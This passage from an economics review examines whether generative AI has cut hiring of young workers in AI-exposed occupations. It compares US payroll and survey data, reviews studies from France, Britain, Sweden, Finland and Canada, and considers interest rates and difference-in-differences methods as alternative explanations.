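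Differences in the kinds of workers covered do not explain it either. When the researchers limited the ACS to full-time civilian employees, as ADP's sample does, the gap was 1.9 points. They then split this full-time group by sector.

| Sector | Share of young workers, ACS | Share of young workers, ADP | Gap in growth, ACS (points) | Gap in growth, ADP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 22% | 34% | −21.3 | −23.1 |
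| Goods production | 20% | 23% | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 21% | 18% | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24% | 16% | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | 14% | 10% | −1.5 | −8.0 |

ADP and the ACS almost agree on professional, information and financial services. The gap is widest in this sector, and ADP has a larger share of its young workers there than the ACS does. But weighting ADP's sector gaps by the ACS shares lowers its overall gap by only about 2 points, so most of the disagreement is within sectors. By a rough calculation, about two thirds of it comes from education, health and public administration.

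In that sector, the two sources disagree mainly about the least exposed jobs, such as cleaning and care. ADP's records show young employment in these jobs growing by 15% in two years, while the ACS shows it shrinking by 12%. For the most exposed jobs, such as office work in hospitals and schools, both show growth, of 7% and 13%.

A change in the survey may explain part of this. Each person who answers the ACS stands for a certain number of people, and the Census Bureau sets these weights so that the totals match its population estimates. It revised the estimates substantially for 2024, mainly because it had a better method for counting migration. The revision most affected people living in a household headed by someone else, who make up 73% of young workers in the least exposed quintile and 62% in the most exposed. The new weights therefore cut the count of the least exposed group by more.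 The Census Bureau advises comparing percentages instead of totals across these years where possible.

The researchers therefore also counted respondents without any weights. The overall gap among full-time employees widened from 1.9 to 4.2 points, and the positive gap in education, health and public administration shrank from 24.5 to 11.2. The wider overall gap still leaves about 9 of ADP's 13 points unexplained. Unweighted counts can also mislead, because they change whenever one group becomes more willing to answer the survey.

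Young people may also have moved from ADP's long-standing clients to employers outside the sample, where the ACS would count them but ADP's figures would not. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the QWI also cover those employers and still show a fall in the most exposed industries.

The ADP percentages are therefore not national estimates. The ACS supports a narrower claim, that young people's employment fell in the most exposed quintile of jobs in professional, information and financial services. It fell there by 8% between 2022 and 2024, with an interval from 4% to 12%, compared with 6% in ADP's records. Multiplying the 19% shortfall by the number of exposed young workers in the country would probably greatly overstate the number of missing jobs. The ACS comparison stops in 2024, and the gap in the ADP sample has since widened from 13 to about 20 points. A later year of the ACS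 could show whether the national gap has widened too.

### How little a monthly survey can detect

Many of the studies that find no AI effect rely on the Current Population Survey (CPS), which interviews about 60,000 households a month but includes few young workers.

Suppose a survey includes 500 recent graduates and 25 of them, or 5%, are unemployed. The standard error of that rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 500), or about 0.97 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about ±1.9 points. The true rate could plausibly be from 3.1% to 6.9%. A comparison between two years includes the error in both estimates, so the measured rate would have to rise from 5% to about 8% before researchers could be confident that unemployment had risen.

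Groups defined by age and occupation are far smaller than 500. Among workers aged 22 to 25, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted 23 to 48 software developers in each month's CPS, 30 to 63 customer service representatives and 17 to 41 home health aides. With 36 developers, chance alone typically shifts the count by 6, or 17%, nearly as large as the shortfall in ADP's records. The estimated number of workers in these series often changes by 20% or more from one month to the next.

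Researchers get around this by averaging over many months and combining occupations into broad groups. Averaging twelve months of data helps less than interviewing twelve times as many households would, because the CPS interviews the same households for several months. Combining occupations makes the groups larger, but it mixes jobs that AI affects a lot with jobs that it barely affects.

### Fewer young people start exposed jobs

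Those repeated interviews also show who has started a job since the previous month. Massenkoff and McCrory used them to compare job starts among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations that Claude covers heavily and in those it does not cover at all. The share of young people starting jobs in uncovered occupations stayed at about 2% a month, while the share starting in the most covered ones fell by about half a percentage point. The two series visibly diverged in 2024.

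Averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, young people entered exposed jobs at a rate 14% lower than in 2022. The result is "just barely statistically significant", and there was no such fall among workers over 25. The main difficulty is that the counts are small. A rate of 2% means 20 starts for every 1,000 young people interviewed, and chance alone typically moves a count of 20 by four or five. Some of the fall may also be a return to normal, because 2022 was an exceptionally good year for job seekers.

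The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reached a similar result with a different grouping of occupations. In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco divided occupations into thirds by exposure and used twelve-month averages of CPS data. Among 20- to 24-year-olds, the employment share of the most exposed third fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. This relative decline of about 5% is roughly half the 11% fall in ADP's exposed jobs, though the ages, occupations and dates differ. Employment shares in the other groups they studied rose or held roughly steady.

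Atkinson and Yamco also found that young people in exposed jobs had not become more likely to move from work into unemployment. The rate at which unemployed young people found exposed jobs followed the same path as the rates for other groups. The change was among new entrants to the labour force, such as people leaving education. The share of them who went straight into one of the most exposed jobs, without a spell of unemployment first, fell by more than 3 percentage points from its peak in November 2023, while the share going straight into the least exposed jobs held steady. This pattern did not match earlier business cycles.

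Like the payroll records and the QWI, the result shows a change in hiring, not layoffs. But in both CPS studies the fall appears a year or more after ChatGPT's release, while Tucker finds it immediately after. A delayed fall fits gradual adoption of AI better, though the CPS is too noisy to date the break precisely. Atkinson and Yamco caution that the cause may be something else correlated with AI exposure, such as education.

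### Unemployment has barely moved

Studies of unemployment mostly find no clear effect of AI. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers with the highest AI coverage to the 30% who had none, and the gap between their unemployment rates hardly changed after ChatGPT's release. They estimate that they could have detected a change of about 1 percentage point in that gap, so a doubling of office workers' unemployment rate from 3% to 6% should have been visible. They also found no clear effect when they used different cut-offs for high coverage, looked only at young workers, or used government data on unemployment benefit claims.

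Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, even found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI. According to Brookings, this finding broadly held under several exposure measures. But because the CPS sample is small, the result mostly concerns workers of all ages, and ADP's records also show little effect for them.

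The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks the share of workers in each occupation, which should change unusually fast if AI is replacing people on a large scale. The lab's first analysis, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, found a broadly stable labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Its update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

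This is good evidence against a large upheaval, but a slowdown in junior hiring would barely show up in it. In the ADP sample, about 7 in every 100 workers are aged 22 to 25, and about 4 of those 7 held exposed jobs in 2022. An 11% fall among those 4 amounts to less than half a worker per 100. Ordinary changes in the occupational mix could easily hide a shift that small, so ADP's finding and Yale's can both be right.

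A shortage of junior jobs should be easiest to see among recent graduates. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined 22- to 25-year-olds in the CPS who had a bachelor's degree but no higher qualification and were not currently enrolled. Fairlie and Wu looked at June, July and August 2026 because graduates' unemployment is nearly 2 percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, and because they thought 2026 might be the first year in which firms used AI widely enough to affect hiring.

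Unemployment among young graduates was not significantly higher in summer 2026 than in the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". Including them added nearly 2 percentage points to the unemployment rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

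The design is well suited to detecting a sudden collapse in 2026 but less suited to detecting a slow decline. If firms had been cutting junior hiring since 2023, the earlier summers would already be worse than normal, so 2026 would not stand out. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, puts new graduates' unemployment at 5.6% in early 2026 and calls their job market the hardest in years. Both findings can be true if the market worsened before 2026 and then stayed poor.

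AI may not have caused that worsening. The New York Fed found that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates and linked the rise to remote work instead, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

### Why fewer hires need not mean more unemployment

Suppose insurers hire 200 fewer graduates as clerks than they otherwise would. The table shows a hypothetical example of what those graduates do instead.

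| What they do instead | Number | How the CPS counts them |
|---|---|---|
| Take a job in a shop or hotel | 90 | Employed |
| Return to study | 50 | Outside the labour force |
| Want work but do not look for it | 20 | Outside the labour force |
| Look for work after a student job as a waiter | 25 | Unemployed, last job waiter |
| Look for a first job | 15 | Unemployed, no occupation |

An employer's records would show 200 fewer hires. Unemployment would rise by only 40 people, and none of them would count as an unemployed clerk, because the CPS records the last job a person held, not the one they want. The 25 former waiters would add to unemployment in an occupation with little exposure to AI. A comparison of occupations would then show unemployment rising less in exposed work, even though that is where hiring fell. This may partly explain Eckhardt and Goldschlag's result. Atkinson and Yamco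 chose not to sort the unemployed by occupation for this reason.

Fairlie and Wu's approach avoids the problem because it counts all recent graduates, whatever job they last held. It would pick up the 40 unemployed people and the 20 who want work but aren't looking. But it would count the 90 who took other jobs as employed and leave out the 50 who returned to study. A hiring slowdown that pushed graduates into worse jobs or further degrees could therefore leave its figures almost unchanged.

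Atkinson and Yamco calculate that even if every 20- to 24-year-old missing from AI-exposed jobs had become unemployed, the overall unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022, because this age group is about 9% of the labour force. The age group's own rate would have risen by about 0.9 points over nearly three years, which a survey with a margin of error near 2 points could miss.

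So hiring can fall while unemployment stays flat, and the CPS studies that measure hiring directly find that it has fallen. But the unemployment results make it unlikely that a large and growing group of graduates want work and have none. If AI has harmed young people's prospects on a large scale, most of the harm must take the form of worse jobs, longer study or delayed careers.

Evidence on whether graduates are taking worse jobs is mixed. Orr and colleagues found that graduates in the most exposed subjects moved towards lower-paying sectors. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that young graduates are less likely to work in jobs that don't need a degree than they were as recently as 2017, and concludes that AI exposure does not appear to be driving their weak job market. The two findings concern different groups, so a shift among graduates of a few subjects could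 fail to show up in the average for all graduates.

### Job advertisements and benefit claims

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, an organisation co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The study estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its path from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that employers never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off.

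The shortfall of 1.5 million jobs is about 4.5% of the roughly 33.4 million white-collar jobs that the old trend would imply. It depends entirely on that trend, and a different starting year could give quite a different number. It also covers workers of all ages, so it doesn't measure how many junior jobs are missing. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the shortfall.

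Their figures on job advertisements relate more directly to beginners. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average. In the economy as a whole, the share was almost unchanged. If 20 in every 100 advertisements were normally for beginners, a 3% to 8% fall would leave between 18.4 and 19.4. The direction fits the payroll and QWI results, but a change this small could also come from employers rewording their advertisements, for example by asking for a year's experience in jobs they still give to new graduates.

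Unemployment benefit claims should pick up layoffs but would miss a hiring freeze almost completely, because a graduate looking for a first job usually cannot claim. A California study by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) at the California Policy Lab used such claims, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite it as a hint of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear effect in national claims data.

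The two results need not conflict. California has a large technology industry, and layoffs there could be too few to show up in national totals. Technology firms also cut staff after the pandemic boom for other reasons, so the California claims are weak evidence about AI. But they are a reason not to assume that only hiring has changed, because most of the data on young workers would not show a rise in layoffs among their older colleagues.

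## Does the pattern appear in other countries?

All the evidence so far comes from the United States, so anything specific to the US job market after 2022 could have caused the gap. Other countries help test this because ChatGPT reached most of the world at the same time, while many other influences on hiring varied by country. New US tariffs and immigration rules, for example, apply only to employers in the US. If young people also lost ground in exposed occupations in France or Sweden, those policies cannot be the main explanation.

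Comparing countries is a weaker test of influences that many of them shared to different degrees. The Bank of England began raising interest rates in December 2021, the US Federal Reserve in March 2022 and the European Central Bank in July 2022, and European rates peaked lower. Many European governments paid firms to keep staff on during the pandemic, while US firms laid off millions and then rehired, so the hiring booms that followed differed. Working from home was also less common in much of Europe. But all three central banks began raising rates within about seven months of each other, shortly before ChatGPT's release, so finding the same pattern abroad does little to rule out higher rates as the cause.

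Labour law affects how any effect of AI on hiring would appear. Where dismissal is slow and expensive, firms that need fewer staff usually stop hiring, which hurts beginners first. The same rules can also delay the effect, because firms that cannot easily move or dismiss people may reorganise work more slowly. The Brussels think tank CEPS plans to use payroll data from the company Acerta for 2021 to 2025 to examine whether European labour institutions soften the effect, according to its *AI Economy Institute (AIEI) Program*.

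| Place | Data | Pattern found | What could mute, delay or distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Records of permanent contracts, to March 2026 | Exposure gap, widest among the young | Costly dismissals, slow AI adoption |
| United Kingdom | Online profiles and job advertisements, 2021–2025 | Exposure gap, mostly in junior posts | A payroll tax rise in 2025 |
| Sweden | Registers of the whole workforce, to June 2025 | Exposure gap among 22- to 25-year-olds | Weak economy, "last in, first out" rules |
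| Large firms in the EU and US | Online résumés, to October 2025 | Exposure gap, mostly in early-career posts | Small firms missing |
| Finland | Population registers, first two years after ChatGPT | No clear exposure gap | Early end date, building slump |
| Canada | Statistics Canada study, November 2026 | Fewer young hires, in less exposed jobs too | Rapid population growth |

### France: fewer hires and fewer departures

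*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that hiring of young people on permanent contracts in France had fallen more in occupations where generative AI can do or assist with more of the work. The study, a joint project of France's central bank, the Banque de France, and a research laboratory at the business school HEC Paris, uses administrative records of people joining and leaving firms from January 2019 to March 2026.

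According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the researchers had a language model judge how well AI could do the tasks in each occupation, taking into account the expertise, physical presence and human contact they require. The tasks came from the occupation directory of France Travail, the public employment service, so the scores do not depend on the O\*NET database that most US studies use. The most exposed occupations include translators, journalists and financial analysts.

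The table shows the changes for 21- to 29-year-olds between November 2022 and March 2026.

| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Hires on permanent contracts | −28.3% | −7.5% |
| Endings of permanent contracts | −23% | −6% |

Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports a 20.8-percentage-point gap in hiring between exposed and other occupations for young workers in France, and a gap of only 3.8 points for an older group. The pattern therefore appears in France, both by exposure and by age.

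The 20.8 points measure a gap in hiring, while the 19% shortfall in ADP's records measures a gap in employment, so the two are not comparable. Suppose that in 2022 employers in an exposed occupation hired 100 young people a year on permanent contracts, and 100 such contracts ended. In 2026 they would hire about 72, and 77 contracts would end, so the number of young permanent staff would fall by 5 a year. In a less exposed occupation that started from the same figures, about 92 hires and 94 endings would reduce the number by about 2. If each occupation had 400 young permanent employees, the employment gap between them would grow by less than 1% a year, even with a 20-point gap in hiring.

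Bergeaud and colleagues also linked the records to a Banque de France survey of firms' AI use. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported using AI intensively and other firms. This is evidence against large job losses at the firms using AI intensively, but we can learn little from it about beginners, who are a small part of most workforces.

The fall in departures makes the cause harder to identify. As in the US, fewer resignations could mean fewer posts to refill. But fewer hires also lead to fewer departures, because many new recruits leave within their first year. The French data are consistent with either explanation or both.

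Le Monde Informatique reports about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among 21- to 29-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. Not all of this fall can be due to AI, since hiring also fell by 7.5% in the least exposed occupations. If 75,000 corresponds to the full 28.3% fall, employers in the most exposed occupations previously made about 265,000 such hires a year. A 7.5% fall would have removed about 20,000 of these, which leaves about 55,000 associated with exposure. Some of the fall may also be a return to normal hiring, since French unemployment was about 7% in late 2022, its lowest since 2008.

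French firms' use of AI raises a further doubt. Genre and Parpais (2026) of the Banque de France found that 67% of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI in early 2026, including experimental and limited use. Only 31% of those users, or about one firm in five overall, had seen productivity gains. The survey left out shops, wholesalers and finance. Firms that haven't seen gains have little practical reason to need fewer beginners. Either managers were hiring less in anticipation of gains, or the firms with gains include many of the largest recruiters of graduates, or something other than AI explains part of the gap.

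### Britain and Sweden

The main British study is by Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London, who analysed millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025 (King's College London, *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK*, 2025). Klein Teeselink compared firms by how exposed their workforces were to AI. *Generative AI* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, reports that highly exposed firms cut employment by 4.5%, almost entirely in junior roles, and became 16 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies. The results therefore show the exposure pattern and something close to the age pattern, though the study measures seniority instead of age.

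But "junior" must cover far more people than beginners. Junior positions fell 5.8%, according to PoliticsHome, a British political news site. If total employment fell 4.5% and nearly all of that fall was in junior positions, those positions must have made up roughly three quarters of the total (4.5 ÷ 5.8 ≈ 0.78). The result is good evidence that senior staff were safer, but it cannot show whether 23-year-olds fared worse than 35-year-olds in junior positions.

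The 4.5% figure is for the most exposed firms 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the falls were largest in high-wage occupations and in London, according to British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*. A typical firm would have seen a smaller effect. Comparing firms also cannot separate the effect of AI from that of a slump in London's finance and technology companies, which employ many exposed workers. British law does not obviously delay the effect, since employers in these years could fairly easily dismiss staff with under two years' service.

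Henseke and colleagues studied British vacancies in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), using an exposure index that accounts for differences between jobs within the same occupation. By mid-2025, postings in exposed occupations were 5.5% lower than if pre-ChatGPT trends had continued. This supports the exposure pattern but cannot test the age pattern, because vacancy data don't record workers' ages.

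The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research charity, advises caution because the vacancy study does not control for changes to National Insurance, a payroll tax that the government raised for employers in April 2025. But the increase added proportionally more to the cost of low-paid staff, such as waiters and cleaners, whose jobs are among the least exposed to AI. It should therefore have narrowed the gap in vacancies between more and less exposed jobs, so it is unlikely to explain the 5.5%.

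A Swedish study is the closest equivalent to the within-firm test on ADP's data. Magnus Lodefalk of Örebro University and colleagues used registers covering the entire Swedish workforce from 2019 to June 2025, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. Within the same employer, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 6.5% in exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones. Because the registers include every employer, young people moving to firms outside the sample cannot explain the result, as they might in ADP's data, which cover only its clients.

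The Swedish researchers attribute the general fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy, but think AI partly explains young people's difficulties. The age pattern is hard to interpret because Swedish firms making redundancies must generally dismiss their most recent recruits first, so cuts made for any reason fall mostly on the young. This rule could explain why young people lost more ground in occupations exposed to AI only if firms were cutting more office jobs than other jobs, which a weak economy could also cause.

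### One method on both sides of the Atlantic

The French, British and Swedish results are hard to compare because each study measures something different. *Across the Atlantic* (Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by applying one method to the United States and the European Union. It uses data from Revelio Labs, which compiles online résumés, for firms with more than 500 positions. After cleaning, the data included 21.3 million job records for the US and 9.5 million for the EU, covering January 2021 to October 2025.

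Their event study follows the one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that compares exposure quintiles within the same firm in the same month. Revelio's data do not record age, so the researchers used seniority levels that Revelio infers with a statistical model. The table shows how far employment in the two most exposed quintiles had fallen by October 2025, relative to the least exposed quintile in the same firms.

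| Seniority | EU, fourth quintile | EU, fifth quintile | US, fourth quintile | US, fifth quintile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry level | −2.8% | −3.2% | −2.8% | −3.1% |
| Junior | −5.0% | −4.0% | −5.1% | −5.3% |

All eight figures are statistically significant. Among senior staff, the differences were close to zero in both regions, so the study finds the exposure pattern and a version of the age pattern in each. The declines are smaller than those in ADP's within-firm test, which is partly to be expected if "junior" includes older people.

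By contrast, the number of associates, the next level up, grew by 17.2% in the EU and 10.3% in the US without any adjustment. If firms stop hiring beginners while existing juniors move up, the junior level should shrink and the associate level should grow, even if no one loses a job. But the growth could also come from how Revelio's model assigns seniority. In customer service, associate employment grew significantly in the EU but not in the US, while the trends for beginners were similar in both.

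There are two reasons to be careful about how closely the US and EU results match. First, they are not independent, because any firm with more than 300 positions in both regions appears in both samples. A multinational's single decision to recruit fewer graduates can therefore affect both results. Second, the samples exclude small firms, which employ a large share of workers in countries such as Italy.

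The choice of exposure score is a bigger problem. Bagnoli and colleagues first tried several scores on junior workers at the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. With the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, junior employment had fallen by 5.4% in the least exposed quintile and 9.2% in the most exposed, a gap of about 4 points. With a score based on the tone of news coverage, weighted by how long workers spend on each task, the falls were 1.9% and 12.4%, a gap of about 10 points. They used the news-based score for the main comparison because it gave declines that increased in order from the least exposed quintile to the most exposed.

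Choosing a score because employment fell in line with it makes it much less surprising to find that pattern later. News coverage of AI and jobs may also respond to hiring cuts, so an occupation could score as exposed because it was already shrinking. These problems affect the comparison between the US and the EU less, since both use the same score, but the estimated gap in each region is probably too large.

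### Where the pattern is missing

In Finland, Kauhanen, Maliranta and Nurmi used population records to compare wages and employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI in the two years after ChatGPT's release. According to Bagnoli and colleagues' summary, the differences were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The records cover the whole population, so the small samples that limit US surveys can't explain this result.

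Timing could matter, because the US gap kept widening after 2024 and a study that stops two years after ChatGPT's release could miss much of a slow effect. A comparison of whole occupations would also barely show a fall limited to workers under 26. Finland's building industry meanwhile went through a severe slump, partly because of higher interest rates. Building jobs are among the least exposed to AI, so the slump would have pulled down the comparison group and hidden a fall in exposed work.

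Evidence from Canada challenges the pattern more directly. In November 2026, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and found that youth hiring had also fallen in occupations with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). This looks like a general slowdown in youth hiring rather than an AI effect. If a general slowdown also explained the US decline, the gap between more and less exposed workers should be small, but in ADP's records it isn't. The two countries may therefore differ in how much AI has affected hiring, or in other conditions at the time.

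Population growth is one possible explanation for the Canadian result. Statistics Canada's earlier article, *Tendances de l'emploi au Canada à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2026), points to major changes in the country's labour market alongside the spread of AI. The population grew by about 3% in 2023, almost entirely through immigration, and many of the newcomers were students and temporary workers. They competed with young Canadians for jobs in shops and restaurants, which mostly have low exposure to AI. Because these jobs are part of the comparison group, that competition could have hidden an AI effect in more exposed jobs. But the simplest reading is still that most of the fall in youth hiring had nothing to do with AI.

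### Did hiring fall more where firms use more AI?

If AI caused the decline, it should be larger in countries where firms adopted AI sooner. France does not fit this prediction easily. The gap in French hiring is large, but *Entreprises françaises* (Mouabbi and Stumpner, 2026) compared firms in twelve euro-area countries and found that French firms report markedly lower AI adoption than the others, even after allowing for firm size and industry. French firms also more often named data protection, privacy and ethics as obstacles.

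The comparison across countries doesn't rule out an AI effect, but it also doesn't yet show the clear link with adoption that would strengthen the case for one. The French study counts hires, and no study puts France, Sweden and Finland on the same scale, so it is unclear whether the French effect is unusually large. Because adoption in France is low, most of the effect there could also be still to come. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a French Treasury (DG Trésor) paper, calls the net effect on total employment uncertain.

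The similar declines in the US and the EU are just as ambiguous. They would be expected if large firms adopted AI at about the same pace in both regions, but also if some other shock hit both regions equally. One possible source of such a shock is the technology industry, where firms on both continents hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and where staff are among the most exposed to AI. *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026), from the French statistics office Insee, reports that IT employment is falling in both France and the United States.

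The foreign evidence therefore counts strongly against explanations that apply only to the US, but only weakly against those that many countries share. A country without access to AI would provide a better test. Italy came closest among large Western economies when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023, but the block lasted only about four weeks, far too short to affect a year's hiring.

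## Did the decline start before ChatGPT, and do interest rates explain it?

Higher interest rates are the obvious candidate for a shock that hit employers on both sides of the Atlantic at about the same time. US rates began to rise in March 2022. If hiring in jobs exposed to AI was already weakening that spring, months before ChatGPT's release, AI cannot have started the decline and may have had little to do with what followed.

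### Vacancies peaked in spring 2022

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, make the fullest case that interest rates explain the decline. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and so has a stake in the answer. They used 238 million US job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025, collected by the data company Lightcast, and sorted occupations by AI exposure using the same scores as the Stanford study. Vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year.

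Employment would fall later than vacancies, and mostly among the young, because their age group depends on new recruits. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine a profession with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If it hires and dismisses nobody for a year, it ends up with no 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Every older group stays the same size because younger workers age into it. A hiring freeze that applied to all ages would therefore look like one aimed at beginners.

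If AI were replacing beginners, ads for junior jobs should have fallen more than ads for senior jobs. In the Lightcast data, the two fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and junior ads stabilised sooner. The Burning Glass Institute's more recent figures give less support to this argument against an AI effect, because they show a slightly smaller entry-level share in industries that use AI widely.

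Job advertisements are also an imperfect guide to hiring. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that advertised vacancies fell more in exposed occupations than in others in early 2020, before generative AI could have been the cause, and conclude that exposed occupations are sensitive to any economic shock. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that hiring rates in ADP's payroll records fell less in exposed occupations than in others during the pandemic. A drop in advertisements in 2022 may likewise overstate the drop in hiring.

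Interest rates may matter more for exposed jobs because of the industries they are in. About 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

Higher rates might also hurt beginners in particular, because a trainee costs money now and pays off later. Suppose training a graduate costs a firm $20,000 today and brings in an extra $24,000 four years from now. At an interest rate of 1%, that gain is worth about $23,100 today, so the firm gains by hiring. At 5% it is worth about $19,700, so the firm is better off without the trainee.

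### Unemployment claims and graduates' first jobs

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, looked for the turning point in each state's monthly records of people claiming unemployment insurance from January 2015 to October 2025. These records list each claimant's last occupation in one of 22 broad groups. The researchers compared the number of claimants with the number of people in each occupation to estimate unemployment risk, roughly the chance that a worker in that occupation is claiming benefits. A gift from Microsoft helped to fund the work.

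This risk is normally 20% to 80% lower in highly exposed work than in the least exposed. The gap widened during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, and narrowed sharply from early 2022, when the risk in the most exposed quintiles began rising from a low point. That rise levelled off after ChatGPT's release. If AI had caused the rise, the rise should have sped up as more firms adopted AI.

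The table gives average unemployment risk for some of the groups.

| Occupation group | Exposure score | 2015–19 | 2022 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 0.74 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Office and administrative support | 0.60 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Business and financial operations | 0.52 | 3.1% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.49 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
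| Healthcare support | 0.24 | 3.5% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Construction | 0.07 | 11.8% | 8.4% | 8.8% |

Between the last two columns, the risk rose 87% in computer work and 5% in construction, but 2022 was an unusually good year, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that AI was the cause. In office support, business and engineering, the risk in 2023–25 was still below its level before the pandemic. Among the groups shown, only computer work was clearly worse than in 2015–19.

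Frank and colleagues also had an algorithm search each quintile's series for abrupt changes. It found one in April 2022 in all five quintiles, and another between April and June 2023 in the three most exposed, where risk then flattened or fell. But the algorithm required at least 12 months between breaks, so after placing one in April 2022 it could not place another before April 2023, and could not detect a second break at ChatGPT's release. Because the April 2022 break appears in all five quintiles, it doesn't show that exposed jobs changed first.

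Because claims data miss most graduates looking for a first job, Frank and colleagues also used online career profiles from Revelio Labs. They calculated whether each graduating class was getting its usual share of the most exposed jobs. For example, if the class of 2021 took 10% of all first jobs in a given month but only 9% of the most exposed ones, its gap would be −10%.

The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly identical paths in their first two years. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI, a shortfall that began months before ChatGPT's release. They had no such shortfall in the least exposed jobs. But they were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, and neither gap changed much when ChatGPT was released. This looks more like a poor job market for graduates in general than an effect of ChatGPT.

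When the researchers counted only jobs that started within 12 months of graduation, the class of 2023 found exposed jobs faster than other jobs, as earlier classes had. Without that limit, graduates of 2023 and 2024 who went into exposed jobs appeared to have searched longer than their classmates, which seemed to support an AI effect. But the data ended in December 2024, so the researchers had followed these two classes for less time than the others.

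Their third source was 3 million university course syllabi, from which they estimated how much of a graduate's coursework covered tasks that language models can do. Graduates with more of this coursework found their first jobs slightly faster after ChatGPT's release and earned slightly more in exposed occupations, which would be surprising if AI had made their skills worthless. But this evidence is thin because the effects are a few hundredths of a standard deviation, Revelio estimates the salaries with a model, and the syllabi date from 2017 or earlier. In the same regressions, the extra pay associated with a more exposed first job shrank by about 70% after the release, as one would expect if AI were having an effect.

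### How an earlier decline undermines the comparison

Economists use the name parallel trends for the assumption that exposed and less exposed workers would have moved together without AI. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, pair it with a second assumption, no anticipation, which means that AI had no effect before the chosen starting date. If the trends were not parallel, the estimate has two parts:

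measured gap = effect of AI + gap that would have opened anyway

ChatGPT had no effect before its release in November 2022, so any gap that opened before then came from other causes. After the release, researchers can observe only the combined effect of ChatGPT and those other causes. If exposed jobs were already losing 4 points a year and lost 6 points a year after the release, ChatGPT's effect might be 2 points a year if the old decline continued, 6 if it stopped, or zero if it sped up to 6 points for another reason.

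Testing whether the earlier gap is statistically different from zero does not solve the problem. Suppose the gap between two groups widens by the same amount every year for reasons unrelated to AI, and the data are so noisy that a test detects one year's change only half the time. The test will also detect the change in the first year after ChatGPT's release half the time, and the researcher will wrongly attribute it to AI. A sound test would lead to that mistake only 5% of the time. Roth and colleagues add that even perfectly parallel trends prove little by themselves. Boys and girls grow at similar rates until about 13 and then diverge, so a researcher relying on parallel trends could wrongly conclude that bar mitzvahs, which take place at that age, cause the difference.

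Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, propose measuring how badly the parallel-trends assumption would have to fail before the conclusion no longer held. Researchers find the largest period-to-period change in the gap between the groups before the event. They then assume that, without the event, later changes could have been at most M times as large, and calculate the range of effects still possible.

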